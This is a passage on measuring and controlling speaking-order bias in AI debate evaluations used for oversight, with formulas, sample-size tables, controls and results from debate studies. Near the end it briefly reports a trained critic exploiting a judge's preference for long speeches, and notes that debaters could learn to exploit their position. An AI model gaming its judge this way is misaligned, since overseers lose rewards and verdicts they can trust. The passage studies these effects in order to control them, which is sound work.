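In tests of up to six rounds, Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate after only one or two, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second. They suggest that the debater defending the wrong answer gets more persuasive as the rounds go on. A growing preference for one position could also lower accuracy, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest positional bias of their judges. Showing the judges the transcripts in both orders and counting the reversed verdicts at each length would help distinguish these explanations. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, tested one to five rounds and also found that accuracy was highest after one. Their two debaters had the same information at each stage,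 so that result is not evidence about speaking order.

### How extra rounds could reverse the effect

Adding rounds should reduce the influence of the opening speech, because that speech makes up half of a one-round debate but only a twentieth of a ten-round one. Whether more rounds also reduce the advantage of speaking last depends on how the judge reads the debate.

A very simple judge might give each speech a weight and be more likely to side with the debater whose speeches weigh more in total. If the opening speech counts twice as much as each of the others, the opener has (N + 1)/(2N + 1) of the weight after N rounds, which approaches one half as N grows.

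Suppose instead that the judge favours recent speeches, so that each one counts 80% as much as the one after it. Every speech by the opener comes just before one by the closer, so the opener's total is 80% of the closer's. That gives the opener 44% of the weight, however many rounds the debate has. The last column of the table shows the result if the judge has both habits.

| Rounds | Opener's weight: opening counts double | Opener's weight: recent speeches count more | Opener's weight: both |
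|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 44% | 62% |
| 2 | 60% | 44% | 53% |
| 3 | 57% | 44% | 49% |
| 10 | 52% | 44% | 45% |

A judge with both habits favours the opener in a one-round debate and the closer in a ten-round one. Two experimenters could report opposite biases for the same judge only because they chose different numbers of rounds.

Real judges may behave differently. If the opening shapes how the judge understands everything afterwards, its influence won't shrink in proportion to its share of the transcript, which may be why *Beyond Inefficiency* describes the first argument as an anchor. If a judge loses track of early speeches in a long transcript, the preference for recent ones could grow with length instead of staying constant. Neither debater can answer the final speech, however long the debate, so a false claim in it may be as effective after ten rounds as after one.

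Debate length can't explain every disagreement between studies. The judges in the detective debates and in Carro's sequential debates tended to favor opposite speaking positions, although both formats gave each side three turns.

### Giving the opener the last word

With equal turns, the opener's win rate is 1/2 + f − l, where f is the value of opening and l that of closing. With an odd number of turns, the debater who opens also closes. In the sequence A, B, A, the opener's win rate becomes

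$$\tfrac{1}{2} + f + l + e$$

where e is the value of having one more speech than the opponent.

When one side has an extra speech, an experimenter can make e small by giving both sides the same total number of words. Lincoln–Douglas debate, an American school format, equalizes speaking time instead. The affirmative side speaks first and last, with speeches of six, four and three minutes, and the negative side has speeches of seven and six, so each side gets thirteen minutes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* names this format as one of its inspirations, but in its debates the side that speaks first does not also speak last.

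Suppose the opener wins 55% of 400 debates with an even number of turns and 75% of 400 debates with an odd number of turns and equal word limits. Then f − l is 5 points and f + l is 25, so opening (f) is worth 15 points and closing (l) is worth 10, each with a standard error of under two points. If the opener had won 55% in both formats, opening would be worth 5 points and closing nothing. This calculation assumes that f and l are the same in both formats, which is doubtful if they change with debate length. Comparing three-turn debates with both two-turn and four-turn debates would give some idea of how inaccurate the assumption is.

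Reversing the order in the second round gives the sequence A, B, B, A, in which each side speaks twice and A speaks both first and last. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses this pattern when a group of judges discusses a debate, showing the judges' first-round arguments in one order and their second-round arguments in reverse. Every judge then has the same average position in the transcript, but one judge has both the first and last positions. If early and late arguments both carry extra weight, that judge gets both advantages.

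With a third speaker, who opens also no longer determines who closes. In the political debates, each speaker who opened did so in two orders, each with a different speaker closing. The researchers described the results only by who spoke first, but their data could be used to check whether it also mattered who spoke last.

A full test would run the same questions in both speaking orders at every length from two turns to six or seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the opener's win rate between two lengths, it would need about 1,600 debates at each length, assuming the debates are independent. Carro's team ran 290 for each pair of models.

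## How to measure and control the order effect in an evaluation

On questions with known answers, judge accuracy has to be split in two before it can reveal an order effect. With p for accuracy when the correct side speaks first, q for accuracy when it speaks second, and each order used in half the debates,

$$\text{mean accuracy} = \frac{p+q}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{first speaker's win rate} = \frac{p+1-q}{2}$$

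Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time when the correct side speaks first (p) and 50% of the time when it speaks second (q). Averaged over both orders, the judge's accuracy is 60%, and the first speaker also wins 60% of the time. An evaluation that always put the correct side first would measure 70% accuracy, and one that always put it second would measure 50%, which is chance. If the same judge reached 65% after questioning a single adviser, the first evaluation would make debate look better than the adviser, even though debate's mean accuracy is lower.

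If a paper reports both mean accuracy and the first speaker's win rate, a reader can calculate p and q from them. p is mean accuracy plus the number of percentage points by which the first speaker's win rate exceeds 50%, and q is mean accuracy minus that number. The same arithmetic applies to presentation order, where "first" means first on the page.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), small models judged simultaneous debates with the correct side's arguments shown either first or second. The first two columns below show the measured accuracies for two of these models, and the other columns are calculated from the formulas.

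| Judge | Correct side first (p) | Correct side second (q) | Mean accuracy | First side's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% | 42.4% | 63% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.7% | 27.3% | 48% | 70% |

Gemma was 15 points less accurate than Llama, but the two leaned towards the first side equally.

### Separating order from skill and stance

If one debater is stronger, or one answer is easier to defend, a win rate can mix those advantages with the effect of order. A logistic model separates them. Let P be the first speaker's chance of winning:

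$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta + (\theta_1 - \theta_2) + \sigma$$

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the skills of the first and second speakers, σ is the advantage of the first speaker's stance (negative if that stance is harder to defend), and β is the order effect. With equally skilled debaters and equally defensible stances, the first speaker wins 50% of debates if β = 0 and 55% if β = 0.2.

Adding terms on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds. Suppose speaking first multiplies a debater's odds of winning by 1.5 and speaking second divides them by 1.5. Suppose also that Debater A's greater skill doubles its odds, and having the correct answer triples them.

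| A speaks | A defends | Odds that A wins | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Correct answer | 1.5 × 2 × 3 = 9 | 90% |
| Second | Correct answer | 2 × 3 ÷ 1.5 = 4 | 80% |
| First | Wrong answer | 1.5 × 2 ÷ 3 = 1 | 50% |
| Second | Wrong answer | 2 ÷ 3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.44 | 31% |

A gains 10 percentage points by moving from second to first when it has the correct answer and 19 when it doesn't, although β is the same in every row. Comparing β therefore makes more sense than comparing percentages when some pairs of debaters are more evenly matched than others.

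The simplest way to estimate all three effects is to run all four combinations of opener and stance. In the sequential debates in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the opener chose its own stance, so each pair of models produced only two of the four combinations on any question. If both models chose the same stance when opening, more data can't separate the order effect β from the stance effect σ. If they chose different stances, the debates isolate β but can't separate skill from stance.

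Carro and colleagues also rated the debaters on the Elo scale, which has the same logistic form. They combined the two orders before fitting the ratings, so they have no estimate of β. On the usual Elo scale, an order effect that gives the first speaker 55% of the wins equals a 35-point rating advantage, and one that gives 60% equals 70 points. In the simultaneous debates, the top-rated debater, o3, was only 98 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 in second place.

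### How many debates it takes

Suppose the first speaker's true win rate is 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual 5% test, an evaluator needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

independent debates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.05 at the bottom is the distance from 50%. Halving that distance roughly quadruples the number.

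| First speaker's true win rate | Gap between p and q | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4 points | 4,900 |
| 55% | 10 points | 780 |
| 60% | 20 points | 190 |
| 65% | 30 points | 85 |

Debates about the same question aren't independent, and how this affects the precision of the estimated order effect depends on which stance opens. If the same stance opens every debate on a question and happens to be the easier one, the opener will win nearly all of them, and 12 such debates give little more information than one. If the two stances take turns opening, the easier one helps the opener in half the debates and hurts it in the other half. Its advantage cancels out, and the estimate can be more precise than one from 12 unrelated debates.

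Treating the question as the unit of analysis handles both cases. The October 2026 researchers did this with a sign-flip test, clustering the verdicts by the claim under debate. To test for an order effect, the first step is to calculate the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two orders for each claim. If order has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. A computer therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

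A presentation swap needs far fewer debates because it compares each debate with itself. Suppose a judge reverses its verdict in 20% of debates, choosing whichever side comes first in 15% and whichever comes second in 5%. The first side's win rate is 55%, as before, but detecting the difference takes only about 155 debates (310 verdicts), compared with 780 verdicts without the swap.

### Six controls

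| Control | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Any systematic link between position and the correct side | The judge's lean in each verdict | Almost nothing |
| Presentation swap | Presentation order, from the average | Any effect of speaking order on the speeches | A second verdict per debate |
| Regenerated swap | Speaking order and presentation order, from the average | The lean in each verdict | A second debate and verdict |
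| Simultaneous turns | The second speaker's extra reply and sole last word | Presentation order | Neither closing speech gets an answer |
| Exchanging stances | The advantage of having the easier answer | Order effects, unless the debaters also change places | A second debate and verdict |
| Counting a reversed verdict as a tie | Decisions that depend on presentation order | Consistent mistakes | A second verdict and fewer decisions |

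Any evaluation can randomize the speaking order. If a separate coin toss sets the order for each of 128 questions, the share of debates in which the correct side speaks first typically differs from 50% by about four points. This changes mean accuracy by less than one point if p is 70% and q is 50%. Putting the correct side first in exactly half the debates removes this error.

A random order can also be kept constant across a comparison. In the October 2026 study, where panels of model judges discussed a debate, the random order of the judges was derived from the debate's identifier. Two panels of the same size discussing the same debate therefore had the same order, so the researchers could change one judge's beliefs without changing the order.

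A presentation swap exchanges the two speeches within each round:

```
            ORIGINAL      SWAPPED

Round 1     A1, B1        B1, A1
Round 2     A2, B2        B2, A2
```

Swapping the two speeches within each round of a simultaneous debate still leaves A2 and B2 after the round they respond to, but in a sequential debate it would put B1 and B2 before the speeches they answer.

Names inside the speeches can also complicate swapping their order. In one debate from Arnesen and colleagues, the debaters call each other "Debater A" and "Debater B", so an evaluator who swaps the speeches must either edit the names or let Debater B appear first. Leaving the names unchanged keeps each letter with the same speeches, so a preference for the letter A can't be mistaken for a preference for the first position.

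Sequential debates need a regenerated swap, which reruns the whole debate with the speaking order reversed. A debate with three turns per model takes seven model calls, six for the speeches and one for the verdict. A presentation swap, which only rejudges the same speeches in the opposite order, raises the total to eight calls, while a regenerated swap raises it to 14. Because wording varies from run to run, evaluators also need to average over many debates, or rerun each debate several times in each order, to show that order caused a change.

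Having both debaters write their speeches simultaneously prevents a first-speaker advantage, whereas rerunning the debate with the speaking order swapped only averages it out. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used simultaneous turns for this reason in 60 three-round policy debates. The debaters could still respond to each other, since each rebuttal had to quote a claim from the opponent's previous speech.

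Debaters' own estimates of who is ahead can't replace a measurement of the order effect, because models tend to overestimate their chances. Prasad and Nguyen had each model privately estimate its chance of winning after every speech. The average estimate rose from 73% to 83% over the debate, and in 62% of debates both sides finished with estimates of at least 75%. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their final estimates still averaged 57%.

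Exchanging stances matters when an evaluation ranks debaters. Arnesen and colleagues had each pair debate every question twice, with stances exchanged the second time, and gave the win to the debater with the higher average confidence from the judge. A debater that earned 80% with the easy answer and 30% with the hard one would win with 55%. When both debaters are copies of one model, they don't differ in skill, so exchanging stances does no more than repeating the debate would.

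Calling a reversed verdict a tie has less effect on accuracy than it might seem. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, accuracy stays at (p + q)/2, exactly as with averaging. Leaving ties out does change the figure, by an amount that p and q alone can't determine:

| Verdicts over the two orders | Judge with few reversals | Judge with many reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 50% | 35% |
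| Wrong both times | 30% | 15% |
| Always sides with the first speaker | 20% | 35% |
| Always sides with the second speaker | 0% | 15% |
| Accuracy without ties | 62.5% | 70% |

For both judges, p is 70% and q is 50%. The second judge looks more accurate because it decides only half the debates, which are probably the easier ones. An accuracy figure that excludes ties should therefore be reported with the share of ties. That share is at least the gap between p and q, so Llama must have reversed its verdict on at least 41% of the debates in the October 2026 study.

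Showing the same debate in both orders to one human judge doesn't work, because the judge will remember the first reading during the second. An evaluator can only give the two orders to different people and compare the groups.

Some changes to a debate may alter the order effect without controlling for it. An odd number of turns helps separate the value of opening from the value of closing, but it gives one side both positions. In joint-answer debates, a prompt telling a model to resist persuasion can shift influence between the models without removing the first-speaker effect. Having every model write its first answer before seeing the others' is a better control in these debates.

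### What a single verdict is worth

Averaging over both orders makes a comparison fair without making any single verdict reliable. With p at 70% and q at 50%, a verdict for the first speaker is right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+1-q} = \frac{0.70}{1.20} = 58\%$$

and a verdict for the second speaker with probability

$$\frac{q}{q+1-p} = \frac{0.50}{0.80} = 62.5\%$$

A verdict against the judge's lean is stronger evidence than one that follows it. For Llama, the same calculation gives 59% when it picked the first side and 72% when it picked the second. Someone acting on a single verdict should therefore consider which side the judge picked, since the mean accuracy of 63% doesn't show this difference.

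### Verdicts as training rewards

In training, each verdict or confidence score is a reward, so errors that would cancel in an average can still affect individual updates. How much they matter depends on which rewards the training method compares.

Arnesen and colleagues had their model write two alternative speeches for the same side of a debate. The reward r for each was the judge's expected final confidence in that side. Training then moved the model towards preferring speech 1 over speech 2 with probability

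$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Only the difference between the rewards matters, so a fixed bonus for a position cancels out if the judge sees both alternatives in that position.

When a model is trained by comparing the rewards of two alternative speeches, the order effect doesn't cancel out if the experimenter randomly draws a position for each speech separately. Suppose the better speech deserves a reward of 0.60 and the worse one 0.55, and the judge adds 0.05 for coming first and subtracts 0.05 for coming second. In a quarter of the comparisons, the better speech comes second and gets 0.55, while the worse one comes first and gets 0.60, so the update favours the worse speech. Over many comparisons the better speech still comes out ahead, but the model learns more slowly. Using the same position for both speeches, or averaging each speech's reward over both positions, avoids the problem.

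Taking more votes from the judge doesn't reduce positional bias if every vote uses the same order. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* averages eight judge votes on each debate, which reduces random variation but not any bias towards a position. In a simultaneous debate, taking four votes in each order would use about the same amount of compute and would also balance out that bias.

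That remedy isn't available in those experiments, where the solver always speaks before the critic. Let p be the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts and q the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. A gap between p and q shows a lean towards the solver or the critic, but not whether position or role causes it. The neutral win rate also isn't 50%. At its best, the solver was right on about 75% of problems, so a judge who made no mistakes would have sided with it about that often.

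The researchers measured the judge's performance throughout training with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily when the solver trained without a critic and held up much longer with one. Tracking p and q too would show whether a decline came from accepting wrong solutions or from rejecting correct ones. This requires some problems with known answers, even if the training doesn't use those answers.

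A debater that knows its position can also learn to exploit it, much as the critic in these experiments exploited the judge's preference for long speeches. In a simultaneous debate, the trainer can prevent this by choosing the presentation order at random after the debaters have finished writing, so that nothing they write can depend on it. This doesn't work in a sequential debate, because each debater can tell its position from the transcript.

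A judge who nearly always picks the first side gives good and bad speeches almost the same reward. Scoring a debate as a tie when the verdict flips after the speaking order is swapped doesn't recover the lost information, because a tie worth half a win to each side gives the same reward as averaging the two verdicts. Kenton and colleagues (2026) also report that preliminary debate runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, though those draws may not resemble ties produced by swapping the order.

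### A controlled evaluation from October 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses both simultaneous turns and a presentation swap of every debate. One pair of statements was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable.

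Judges chose a statement before and after the debate, so the researchers could separate what judges learned from what they already knew. The table shows how often human judges chose correctly.

| What the human judges did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned one adviser, who argued for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
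| Read a debate, then voted in groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Voted in the same groups, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The first gain and the two voting gains were statistically significant. The members of each voting group never met, because the researchers formed the groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate.

The comparison with the adviser is less certain than the headline suggests. The people who read a debate started ten points lower than the adviser group, so they had more room to improve. They finished nine points ahead, with a standard error of about eight points. Speaking order is unlikely to explain much of this. Of the 92 people who read a debate, 50 saw one order and 42 saw the other. Even if they favoured the first side by 61% to 39%, that imbalance would have changed their accuracy by only about one point.

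Model judges started with much higher accuracy, presumably because they had met many of the facts in training.

| Model judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
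| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were significant, and GPT-5.2's is borderline (p = 0.044). The researchers treated single judges' verdicts as independent because the correlation between verdicts on the same topic was at most 0.04. With about 20 verdicts per topic, a correlation of 0.04 would still make the standard error about a third larger. GPT-5.2's gain might not remain significant after that adjustment, but this test depends on the correlation between changes of verdict, which could be lower.

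For the small models, averaging over the two orders hides a very large order effect. Llama's accuracy rose from 74% to 83% when the correct side came first and fell to 42% when it came second. If only the first order had been tested, debate would have appeared to raise Llama's accuracy by nine points, and if only the second had been tested, to lower it by 32. The average, a loss of 12 points, is a fair summary of the two results but a poor measure of the quality of the arguments, since Llama so often sided with whichever came first. Gemma lost accuracy in both orders, so the conclusion that debate made it worse holds whichever side came first. If the numbering of the two statements changed along with the order of the speeches, some of these gaps could come from a preference for "Statement 1".

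The researchers also gave some judges a true or false belief about the general topic in their instructions, such as that nobody has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. Order still had a large effect on the small models, but no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4. In the two orders, Claude was right 91% and 96% of the time when its belief was true, and 7% and 9% of the time when it was false. Swapping the order would therefore have revealed almost none of the errors it made with a false belief.

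### What to report

A reader can check a debate evaluation for order effects if it reports:

- whether the debaters wrote in sequence or simultaneously, how many turns each had, and who spoke last
- how the evaluators set the order of speeches in the judge's prompt, and whether names, numbers and answer options moved with the speeches
- judge accuracy with the correct side first and with it second, and the number of debates behind each figure
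- the first speaker's win rate, with a margin of error that treats the question as the unit
- how many verdicts reversed after a swap, how many changed when the judge read the same order again, and how the evaluators scored the reversals
- for questions without a correct answer, how often each stance won in each position
- for training, whether a debater's role fixes its position, and the judge's accuracy for each side at several points during the run
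- the individual verdicts, each with its question, debaters, stances and order
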